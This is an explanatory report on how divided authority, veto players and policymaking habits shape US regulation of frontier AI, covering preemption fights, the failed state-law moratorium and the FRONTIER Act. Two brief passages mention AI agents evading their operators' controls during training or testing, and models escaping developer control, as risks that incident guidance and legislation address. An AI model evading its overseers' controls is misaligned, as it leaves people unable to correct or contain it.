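# Divided Authority and Policymaking Habits in the Regulation of Frontier AI

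## Who holds authority over frontier AI

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models, which are developed by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No single public body governs them. In the United States, Congress, the president, several federal agencies, the courts and the fifty states share authority. The European Union has a binding statute that applies to the same companies when they sell in Europe, and Britain and China have their own arrangements. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described American states in early December 2026 as moving ahead with AI rules while the country still had no comprehensive federal law.

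A government's response to a new model therefore depends on the model itself, whose agreement the law requires, who can act without asking for it, and how that government usually makes policy.

### Polyarchy

Polyarchy means rule by many. Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, political scientists at Yale, brought the word into modern political science in *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953). Dahl explained why they chose it in *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale* (1984). People used "democracy" both for an ideal that no country fully reaches and for the political systems of actual countries such as the United States, and Dahl and Lindblom wanted a separate word for the actual systems. "Polyarchy" was an old word, by then out of use, that the Oxford English Dictionary defined as the government of a state or city by many, as opposed to monarchy.

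Their book sorted the ways people control one another in a large society. Hierarchy is control by leaders, bargaining is control among leaders, and the price system is control both of and by leaders. Polyarchy is control of leaders, in which ordinary citizens have a fairly high degree of power over the people who govern them. Dahl later found it more useful to treat polyarchy as a set of institutions. His *Polyarchy* (1971) describes it as a kind of regime that tolerates organised opposition and lets most adults take part. By 1984 he listed seven institutions, including near-universal suffrage, fair elections, free expression and the freedom to form opposition parties, and counted about 40 countries out of 160 that had all seven to a high degree.

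Dahl's criteria for polyarchy don't specify how many bodies must agree before a law can pass. Britain and the United States both meet them, yet a British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually enact its programme, while an American president whose party controls both chambers often cannot. This difference matters more for AI regulation than whether a country meets Dahl's criteria, so this report uses "polyarchy" more broadly, to mean government in which many independent centres hold authority and none can settle policy alone. This is close to the old dictionary meaning, and closer to what Dahl and Lindblom called bargaining than to what they called polyarchy. Economists use the word differently, for a system in which any one unit can approve a project by itself.

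### Blocking others and acting alone

Critics of such a system often call it fragmented. The word runs together two powers whose effects are close to opposite.

One form of authority is the power to block. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. His veto ended the bill, although the legislature had passed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, treats S.B. 1047 as the peak of state ambition, since the laws that followed were much lighter. A veto point is a stage at which someone can stop a proposal, such as the governor's desk. A federal bill has to pass many of them: committees, a vote in each chamber, the sixty votes that most Senate bills need to end debate, and the president's signature. Elections change these obstacles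 less than one might expect. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterms gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Congress that opens in January 2027. That is four short of sixty in the Senate, and well below the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a presidential veto.

The federal government can also act alone. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control directive that cut off people without US citizenship from Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's models. Congress did not vote on it, and no state had a say.

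Existing policy is more likely to survive when more bodies can block changes to it, while new policies, including contradictory ones, are more likely when more bodies can act alone. The United States has many bodies of both kinds, so it can lack a comprehensive federal statute and still produce many AI laws. *Mapping AI Policy*, from the Institute for Law & AI, puts the number of state AI bills enacted in 2025 at almost 150. A trade group's count, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), is 131. The totals depend on what counts as an AI bill, and most of these laws concern matters such as deepfakes and have little to do with frontier models.

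### Which models the law treats as frontier AI

"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators usually set a threshold for the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the leading House bill, covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth as many. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach the House bill's threshold and under 12 days to reach the EU's.

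CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in US bills to an executive order by President Joe Biden, which the Trump administration has since repealed. Some bills add a test of company revenue or training cost. The EU can designate a smaller model directly if it judges the model dangerous enough.

President Donald Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has no training threshold. Instead, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models" using classified measurements of their hacking ability. Testing what a model can do is closer to the actual worry, but outsiders cannot check where the cutoff is. The same model could easily count as frontier AI in Brussels but not in Congress, and the agency's decision would be secret.

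### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state rule that contradicts a valid federal statute gives way even if Congress never mentioned the states. Congress can also write preemption into the statute, either as a ceiling, which bars states from going beyond the federal rule, or as a floor, which displaces only weaker state rules.

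Suppose Congress gave developers seven days to report a serious safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours. A 2026 Utah bill would have allowed 15 days. A federal floor would leave New York's shorter deadline in force and displace one like Utah's, while a ceiling would displace both. The House is now arguing over this choice. The FRONTIER Act as introduced was a ceiling for several kinds of state rule, and Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, proposed in November to make it a floor.

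A federal floor also leaves open who decides whether a state law is "more protective", a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A state might require faster incident reports but weaker audits than the federal rule. Unless Congress named someone else to decide, a judge would have to compare the two, which would give courts a new opportunity to block the state law.

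### Policymaking habits

Formal powers leave officials much choice of method, and officials tend to choose what they know. A policymaking habit is a government's customary way of making policy, which it uses because it is familiar rather than because the problem calls for it.

A possible American example came in October 2026, when three federal bodies issued guidance for incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, evade their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that draw on the government's existing framework for cybersecurity incidents. These agencies often issue voluntary guidance adapted from older fields, so they may have done so here out of habit. The approach may also suit the problem, since containment and recovery matter in both kinds of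 incident. One document cannot show which explanation is right. Better evidence would come from checking whether a government uses the same tool for quite different problems, and whether other governments facing the same problem use a different one.

### American authorities in December 2026

Each American authority combines the two powers differently, and others can undo what each one does. In the table, CAISI stands for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models.

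| Authority | What it can start alone | What it can block | Who can undo its act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Hearings, subpoenas and investigations. A statute also needs the president's assent, or two-thirds of both chambers | New statutes, spending and, in the Senate, senior appointments | The president by veto, before a bill becomes law; courts, if a law is unconstitutional; a later Congress |
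| President | Executive orders, instructions to agencies, voluntary agreements with companies | Bills, by veto; most plans of executive agencies | The next president; Congress by statute; courts |
| Commerce Department, including CAISI | Commerce: export rules and trade blacklists. CAISI: voluntary guidance, and tests of models whose developers agree | Commerce: exports of chips and other controlled technology. CAISI: nothing | The president; Congress; courts, on narrow grounds for export controls |
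| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigations, cases against unfair or deceptive business practices, policy statements | Particular company practices, through orders that courts can review | Courts; Congress; a later commission |
| Justice Department | Lawsuits against state laws; criminal prosecutions | Nothing until a judge agrees | Courts, by rejecting the case; the president or attorney general, by dropping it |
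| Federal courts | Nothing, until someone brings a case | Enforcement of any statute, order or rule that they find unlawful | Higher courts; Congress, where the ruling rests on a statute |
| States | Their own statutes, and enforcement by state attorneys general | No federal law, though they can sue to stop a federal action | Congress by preemption; federal courts; the state's own legislature |

The Commerce row covers two offices with very unequal powers. In November 2026 Commerce used an interim rule to restrict Chinese developers' access to computing power through overseas data centres, and a week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, a register of foreign firms to which American exports need a licence. CAISI has no comparable power. Five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreed to let it examine models before release,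 but any of them could presumably withdraw, so each can veto government testing of its own models. El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, a longer version of an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and adds that it has no permanent head and no longer publishes its findings. The report contrasts this with car safety, where federal officials crash-test cars, publish the data and set binding standards.

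The office was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn, after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Its independence is in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will soften or bury its findings. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it more money and attention, which is a plausible hope given its budget of $10 million a year.

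In October Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* lists the FTC chairman among the force's four leaders, who report to the president and his chief of staff. The force is not in the table because its job is coordination. Any legal power it uses will have to come from the agencies its members run.

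The states are stronger in practice than they look in the last two columns. Developers have little reason to build a separate model for each state, so one large state's rule can shape a product sold everywhere. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The Institute for Law & AI describes the two laws as the beginnings of a de facto national standard.

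Trump cannot repeal state AI laws himself. In December 2025 he told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The objection looks strong because a policy statement does not bind a court, though a judge could still find the FTC's reasoning persuasive.

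Formal powers do not fully determine who holds authority, however. The White House cannot veto state bills, but in February 2026 it wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's frontier AI bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor says he withdrew it and will bring it back. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, while suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were still pending. The suits may have influenced the legislature, but Colorado had already postponed the original act before replacing it, so they are at most part of the explanation.

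Companies also hold some authority. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and argues that no structure connects the three. Developers build and decide, outside evaluators can examine and warn, and governments can regulate only within their borders. Each company can slow its own work but not its rivals' work. In the terms used above, a developer can act alone almost freely but cannot block anyone else, and governments are in much the same position with one another.

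How do the division of authority and each government's habits together change what gets decided about frontier AI, and is the change for the better? These questions need separate answers. A country with many veto points may well pass fewer AI laws, but whether that is a loss depends on which laws it would otherwise have passed.

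## How required agreement produces delay

Political scientists usually explain legislative delay by asking who has to agree before a law can change. George Tsebelis built a general theory on that question. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is required to change existing policy. The American House, Senate and president are veto players, as is each party in a European coalition government. This definition lets Tsebelis compare countries with very different constitutions by how easily policy can change in each.

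### Veto players

The strictness of safety duties on AI developers can be placed on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (strict rules). Each player has an ideal point, the policy that player likes best, and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. If existing policy, the status quo, is at 2 and the only veto player's ideal point is 4, that player prefers anything between 2 and 6 to the status quo, because all those policies are closer to 4. Tsebelis calls the set of policies that can beat the status quo its winset.

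Adding a second veto player at 3, who accepts only policies between 2 and 4, shrinks the winset to that range because both players must agree. A third player at 3.5 would accept anything between 2 and 5. That includes everything the other two can agree on, so adding this player does not change the winset. A player at 1 would reject every increase and leave the winset empty.

Adding a veto player can therefore shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it, because the new player can only reject options the others would accept. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, says that the others "absorb" a player whose ideal point lies among theirs, as 3.5 lies between 3 and 4. So the number of institutions is a poor guide to the size of the winset. A French president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority adds no real obstacle. But when François Mitterrand,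 a Socialist facing a right-wing majority, refused to sign the government's ordinances, the majority had to pass them through parliament as ordinary laws.

The distance between players matters as well as their number. If the two required players sit at 3 and 4, they can't agree to change a policy that already lies between those points, and if they sit at 3 and 9, they can't agree to change anything from 3 to 9. But disagreement inside a chamber makes change easier when several issues are involved, because a divided chamber can form many different majorities and will accept some changes that a single person at its centre would refuse. Tsebelis suggests that this is why President Bill Clinton's ambitious health plan failed in the 1990s while smaller changes later passed.

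Until 1987, a convention let each member government of the European Community block decisions in the Council of Ministers. The Single European Act then introduced decisions by a large majority, and Tsebelis credits the new rule with hundreds of pieces of legislation and a completed single market within five years. The governments adopted the rule because they already wanted a single market, so it probably deserves only part of the credit.

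None of this implies that easier change is better. In *Veto Players*, which sets out the full theory, Tsebelis (2002) takes no position on which institutions are best. In his account, people who dislike the status quo should want a system that can change quickly, and people who like it should want the opposite.

### The gridlock interval

Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) applied similar reasoning to the United States Congress. His model places everyone on one line and leaves parties out. The outcome depends on the positions of a few pivotal members, whose votes complete a majority of the size the rules require. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the book, the median member first proposes a bill or accepts the status quo. The filibuster pivot, whose vote completes the three-fifths needed to end debate in the Senate, then decides whether the bill can proceed. The president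 signs or vetoes it, and Congress may override a veto by two-thirds.

In a simple example, members' ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a single body represents both chambers, and the president's ideal point is 2.

- The median member is at 5.
- A bill to tighten the rules draws its support from the strict end. Counting down from 10, three-fifths of members lie above 10 − 6 = 4, and two-thirds lie above 10 − 6.67 = 3.33. The president will veto most such bills, so supporters need the member at 3.33, who is the override pivot.
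- A bill to loosen the rules draws its support from the lax end. The president will usually sign it, so its supporters need only three-fifths. Counting up from 0, that takes them to the upper filibuster pivot at 6.

Policy cannot change if the status quo is between 3.33 and 6, a range called the gridlock interval. If policy is at 4, the president and the third of members below 3.33 will defeat any increase, and the two-fifths of members above 6 will filibuster any cut.

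A status quo of 2.5 is below the override pivot at 3.33, so policy can rise, but not all the way to the median's 5. The member at the override pivot is 0.83 points from the status quo and will accept a policy up to the same distance above 3.33, which sets the limit at 4.17. The median member proposes 4.17, the president vetoes it, and the members above 3.33 override him.

| Existing policy | What Congress can pass | What sets the limit |
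|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Nothing: the override pivot would accept up to 5.67, so the median gets its ideal |
| 2.5 | 4.17 | The override pivot at 3.33 |
| 3 | 3.67 | The override pivot at 3.33 |
| 3.33 to 6 | No change | The override pivot blocks increases; the filibuster pivot blocks cuts |
| 6.5 | 5.5 | The filibuster pivot at 6 |
| 8 | 5 | Nothing: the filibuster pivot would accept down to 4 |

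The effect of a blocking rule depends heavily on where policy starts. A reader made this point in a letter on the political scientist Nyhan's blog (2010), disputing the idea that the filibuster generally moderates bills instead of blocking them. The filibuster moderates a bill when the status quo lies a little outside the gridlock interval, as at 6.5 in the table, but has no effect on the outcome when the status quo is extreme.

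Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, although the example implies that it should have. A country with no AI rules is at 0, far outside the interval, and a bill at the median's 5 should pass easily over the president's veto. Existing policy may not really be at 0, because state laws, lawsuits and voluntary testing already constrain developers. Members may also cluster near the lax end of the scale, or many may care too little about the subject to spend time on it. We can't use the model to tell which explanation is right, because nobody observes members' ideal points directly.

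### Policy drift

So far we have assumed that the status quo stays in place until someone changes it. Tsebelis recognized that this is a simplification. In his 1995 article, he notes that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo", and that the capacity to act matters most when doing nothing would produce a worse outcome than existing policy.

Hacker (2004) found in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* that American social programmes had survived most attempts to cut them since the 1970s, yet protected people less because work and family life had changed while the programmes had not. He called this policy drift, meaning that a rule's effects change because the world has changed while its text has not.

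A training-compute threshold is a likely candidate for drift. If developers learn to reach the same ability with less computation, a law that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations will miss models it was meant to cover. Drift can also make a law broader. As chips get cheaper, more developers will cross a fixed threshold, including some whose models are no longer near the frontier. The larger effect will vary by law, but a duty written around today's dangers will probably weaken as models acquire abilities that its drafters didn't consider.

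Suppose Congress sets policy at 5 and AI progress reduces its effect by half a point a year. Over the next three years and four months, policy slides from 5 to 3.33. Congress can pass nothing during that time, even though the share of members who want stricter rules grows from half to two-thirds. After that, the model on its own predicts small corrections. Once policy slips to 3.3, Congress can raise it to about 3.37, and it can do the same a little later.

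A jump requires an extra assumption. Tsebelis suggests that if changing a law takes effort, players won't make a change that leaves policy only slightly different. Suppose Congress acts only when it can move policy by at least two points. It then waits five years and four months, until policy has fallen to 2.33, and raises it to 4.33. A Congress that needed only a simple majority and no presidential signature would have acted after four years, when policy was at 3, and returned it to 5. In this example, requiring the extra agreement delays the law by 16 months and makes it weaker.

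News can also cause a jump. If an accident convinced members that the rules achieved only 1, rather than the 3.5 they had assumed, Congress could go straight to 5. The theory therefore predicts long inaction followed by a sudden large change for a fast-moving technology, provided that legislating takes considerable effort or that information arrives in bursts rather than gradually.

Drift is often deliberate, and a group that benefits from it only has to block new legislation. Hacker's main example is ERISA, a 1974 statute on employee benefits. A little-noticed clause exempted employers' self-funded health plans from state regulation. Employers rushed to set up such plans and then kept Congress from revising the clause. Hacker attributes their success to lobbying strength, the complexity of the issue and American institutions' bias towards the status quo.

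### Trading duties for preemption

Legislators who seem unable to agree on one issue may be able to reach a deal when they bargain over two. In AI policy, the obvious trade gives one side federal duties on developers and the other side preemption of state law. Tsebelis's method extends to bargaining over two issues. Each player has an ideal point on a plane and still prefers policies closer to it.

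A policy can be described by a pair of numbers. The first is the strictness of federal duties, and the second is the extent of preemption, from 0 (states remain free) to 10 (a complete ceiling). The status quo is (2, 2). A safety advocate whose ideal policy is (8, 2) wants stricter duties but no more preemption, while an industry ally whose ideal is (2, 8) wants more preemption but no stricter duties. Each would veto a bill that dealt only with the other's issue. Both would accept a package at (5, 5), because it is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, from each ideal point, while the status quo is 6 away from both.

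Other legislators may complicate the trade. The table gives the distance from each legislator's ideal point to the status quo and to two packages. A legislator accepts a package if its distance is smaller than the status quo's.

| Legislator | Ideal point | Status quo (2, 2) | Package (5, 5) | Package (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocate | (8, 2) | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Industry ally | (2, 8) | 6.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
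| Moderate who defends state powers | (5, 0) | 3.6 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Opponent of federal rules | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

The moderate would have voted for stricter duties alone but votes against (5, 5) because of the preemption. A smaller package at (4, 3) wins the moderate back and keeps the original two. If the bill also needs the opponent of federal rules, no package works, because that legislator loses on both issues. So the trade helps when each blocker can gain more on one issue than they lose on the other. It splits a coalition when members who agree on duties disagree about preempting state law. The example gives both issues equal weight, and a legislator who cares much more about one of them will be harder to win over with concessions on the other.

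Majority rule makes packages easier to find but less stable. Tsebelis shows that when three legislators decide by majority on two issues and their ideal points don't fall on one line, some alternative can always defeat the status quo. A newly passed package becomes the status quo, so it can be defeated in the same way.

A trade that both sides like at first can also become bad for one of them through drift. Suppose the (5, 5) package passes and AI progress then erodes the duties while the preemption clause keeps its full force. Once the duties fall below about 2.8, the safety advocate is further from their ideal than before the deal. The industry ally is closer to theirs than ever and has a strong reason to block an update. The old arrangement might have drifted too, but states could have revised their own laws, and the deal removed that option. ERISA followed roughly this course. The comparison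 suggests that a legislator who trades preemption for duties should care about how Congress or an agency will update the duties as well as how strict they are at the start.

### Do more veto players mean fewer laws?

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested his theory by counting significant laws on working time and working conditions in Western Europe between 1981 and 1991. He expected governments with more parties, or with parties further apart, to pass fewer of these laws. He also expected a government to pass more of them the longer it lasted and the more it differed from its predecessor. The results supported the theory. He reported in 2000 that the relationship was significantly stronger in coalitions that needed every member party's votes than in other kinds of government. This makes sense because a party whose votes are not needed can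 sometimes disagree without stopping a law. But labour law is a favourable case for the theory, because it divides left from right fairly predictably. AI regulation divides parties internally, so the distance between parties may be a worse guide to how much law a government passes.

At first, American evidence seemed to count against the theory. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew listed 267 major laws enacted between 1947 and 1990, using journalists' end-of-session reviews and later judgements by policy specialists. Congress passed about 12.8 of these laws per two-year term when one party held the presidency and both chambers, and about 11.7 under divided control, so three veto players who disagreed produced nearly as many major laws as three who broadly agreed.

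Krehbiel's model can explain this. If the president in the worked example moves from 2 to 5, so that he agrees with the median member, the gridlock interval shrinks from 3.33 to 6 down to 4 to 6. The filibuster alone keeps three-quarters of the original interval in place. Krehbiel therefore argues that divided government matters little and that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Tsebelis replies to Mayhew in much the same way, arguing that the Senate minority almost always has enough seats to block a bill, so major laws need support from both parties whoever is president.

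Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, objected to counting major laws without counting the problems that needed them. Twelve major laws are a good record if the country faces fifteen large problems, but a poor one if it faces forty. She used unsigned editorials in the *New York Times* to list the issues before each Congress, treated an issue as salient if the paper ran at least four editorials on it, and calculated the share of those issues that ended in deadlock. Brookings' *Polarized We Govern* reports her finding that, between 1947 and 2012, deadlock grew as the median members of the House and Senate moved apart, whether or not the same party controlled both. That is close to what Tsebelis's argument about distance predicts. Brookings' *3 charts that capture the rise in congressional gridlock* reports that deadlock has become more frequent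 over time, with the Congress of 2011–12 tied for the worst record in the series. Measuring deadlock against a list of issues is an improvement, though Binder's method leaves one newspaper's editors to decide what counts as a problem.

Binder's correction doesn't show that divided government is the main cause of deadlock. In *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock*, Jones (2001) describes the effect Binder found in 1999 as mild and no larger than that of several other causes. He also cites Edwards, Barrett and Peake (1997), who found that more of the bills a president opposes fail under divided government, but no more of those he supports.

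Later studies suggest that the effect of divided government on lawmaking depends on how important a law must be to count. Howell, Adler and colleagues studied 1945 to 1994 and found fewer landmark laws under divided government, no substantive difference for laws one step below landmark, and more trivial laws. In Ansolabehere and Palmer's record of significant acts from 1789 to 2010, unified control was associated with one additional act per Congress in the nineteenth century and four in the twentieth. Party control could not explain the long-run trends, and far more significant acts passed under Richard Nixon and a Democratic Congress in 1969 than under William McKinley and a Republican one in 1897.

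A comprehensive AI statute would probably count as a landmark law, the kind for which divided control seems to matter most, though a later amendment to one of its thresholds probably would not. But these studies are better evidence that required agreement prevents laws than that it delays them, because they count what happened in each two-year Congress, and a reform that passes five years late still counts as a success.

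### What the models leave out

Krehbiel assumes that the median member decides which proposal reaches a vote, but in practice committee chairs and party leaders hold much of that power. When the status quo is 1, many policies could pass, and a leader at 3 who controlled the final wording could offer 3 and get it, although the median would prefer 5. A leader can also decline to schedule a bill. With the status quo at 2.5, a leader at 2 would rather have no vote than see policy rise to 4.17. Such a leader has an effective veto, even though the rules don't grant one. Parties may also block a bill that many of their members like so that their opponents don't get the credit.

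Both models also assume that legislators know which policies they prefer. But a member may favour strict rules if AI models will soon be dangerous and light rules if they won't, without knowing which is true. This uncertainty can encourage waiting, since a mistaken law is hard to repeal in a system with many veto players. It can also make agreement easier, because members who can't tell who will gain from a rule have less reason to fight over it. Members also respond to drift only if they notice it.

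Lobbying fits the model more easily, as pressure that moves ideal points. Opponents of a bill can lobby efficiently because they need to persuade only the pivotal members. In the worked example, moving the override pivot from 3.33 to 2.9 lowers the most that Congress can pass from 4.17 to 3.3, twice as far as the pivot moved, even though the median member's views stay the same. Moving the pivot to 2.5 prevents any increase.

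Finally, the models describe changes that need agreement, but officials can make some changes without it. Tsebelis expects more of this where legislatures are deadlocked. Judges and bureaucrats may then make policy themselves, he argues, because veto players who couldn't pass a law will also struggle to pass one overruling a judge or bureaucrat.

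## How Congress has handled frontier AI

Members of Congress made four main attempts to settle national AI policy from May 2025 onward, and none had become law by 4 December 2026. Republican leaders tried to attach limits on state AI laws to a budget bill, then to a defence bill, then to a package on children's online safety. A Republican and a Democrat in the House instead proposed a bill that would place federal duties on developers in exchange for displacing some state laws.

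### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would bar states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models and automated decision systems. The bill also included President Trump's tax cuts, so Republicans had strong reasons to vote for it whatever they thought of the clause. The House passed it 215 to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted yes, then said she hadn't known the clause was there and would have voted no if she had. The House vote is therefore weak evidence that a majority wanted the clause.

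The budget bill also offered a way around the filibuster. Congress handled it through reconciliation, a procedure for bills that carry out a budget plan. Senate rules limit debate on such a bill to 20 hours, so opponents can't block it by prolonging debate, and a simple majority can pass it. Republicans held 53 Senate seats at the time, too few to end debate on an ordinary bill.

In return for the speed, the Senate restricts what a reconciliation bill may contain. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its effect on policy. The Senate parliamentarian, an official who interprets the chamber's rules, advises on whether the objection is valid. If it is, keeping the provision takes 60 votes. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably have failed this test because it restricted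 states but barely affected the federal budget.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband money. The federal Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme had $42.5 billion to help states extend internet service. Under the rewritten clause, a state that wanted certain BEAD funds had to stop enforcing its AI laws. Cruz said the condition applied only to $500 million in new money. Democrats argued the wording put states' existing grants at risk too.

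Redrafting the clause to satisfy the Byrd rule got it past the parliamentarian but weakened the moratorium before any senator voted on it. A state could now keep its AI laws by giving up the money, and the states with the most ambitious laws might well have done so.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would block state laws protecting children and performers, including Tennessee's law against AI imitations of a singer's voice. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some of these laws, but she abandoned the deal after deciding that the exemptions were too weak. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) credits her with forcing the vote that removed the clause. The Senate struck it out by 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting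 against removal.

Cruz voted to remove his own provision, so fewer senators disliked it than voted against it. Once it was certain to lose, its supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it. But removing it took only a simple majority, so the 47 Democrats needed only four Republican votes.

### Must-pass bills

Republican leaders tried again within five months. On 18 November 2025 Trump asked them to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence authorisation bill "or pass a separate Bill". Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reports that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the same day that Republicans were considering it.

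Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than six decades, so it is the standard example of a must-pass bill, which Congress has strong reason to enact and to which members attach unrelated provisions. Party leaders and the armed services committees negotiate much of the final text in private. Each chamber then votes on the whole bill, so a provision included in the text no longer needs its own majority. But the defence bill, unlike a reconciliation bill, needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so the minority party can insist that leaders leave a provision out.

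The ban on state AI laws never got into the text of the defence bill. In early December Scalise conceded that the bill wasn't the best place for it, and on 11 December Trump turned to an executive order against state AI laws. Democratic senators had enough votes to hold up the bill, but several Republicans also opposed the ban, and no recorded vote shows which group mattered more.

After the second failure, the administration looked for another bill to attach preemption to. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*, drawing on a *Washington Post* newsletter, reported a plan to add it to a package of children's online safety bills that might attract Democrats.

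Attaching unrelated policy to larger bills looks like a policymaking habit, because members of both parties do it for quite different problems. In November 2026 lawmakers tried to use the next defence bill to limit chip exports. Lau and colleagues describe one measure that would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, both supported adding chip restrictions.

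Congress has a practical reason to attach AI measures to larger bills, since a separate bill may never get time for a vote. But chip controls fit a defence bill better than preemption of state AI laws does, and they had the support of both House leaders. Attaching preemption to a larger bill solved the problem of getting a vote but did little to win over members who objected to preemption.

### The White House framework and Blackburn's draft

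In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to enact a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of differing state rules. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the other requests as protecting children, keeping electricity costs from surging, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI. None of these directly addresses the danger that a frontier model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

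Blackburn's rival draft would also have set one national rulebook, but it would have required much more of companies in exchange. Developers would have owed users a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The draft also included protections for children and performers and would have ended Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

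Blackburn therefore accepted federal preemption in principle, although she had helped kill the moratorium. She disagreed with the White House about what Congress should require of companies in return. Any sponsor who wanted both her vote and the administration's support would have had to settle that disagreement before seeking Democratic votes. The framework set out aims but no statutory text, so it was left to Congress to resolve it.

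### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members of each party joined them. The draft combined preemption with binding duties, which neither of the 2025 proposals had done. It would also have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, $300 million over three years.

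Trade groups including the Business Software Alliance supported the proposal, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, attacked its preemption clause. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the proposal "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the proposed freeze on state laws. The signers included the Republican sponsor of Utah's failed frontier bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. They feared that technology companies would use the clause in court to get other state measures struck down.

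The same six House members introduced the frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. The June incident deadlines in the table come from Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and the July terms come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced in July |
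|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Basic duties for anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Further duties for "large" developers (over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years) and "very large" ones (over $5 billion and at least $10 billion) |
| Audits | A licensed auditor every six months | Large developers: a yearly audit by an independent third party. Very large developers: also a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |
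| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if there is such a risk |
| Preemption | State laws on how developers build models | State duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
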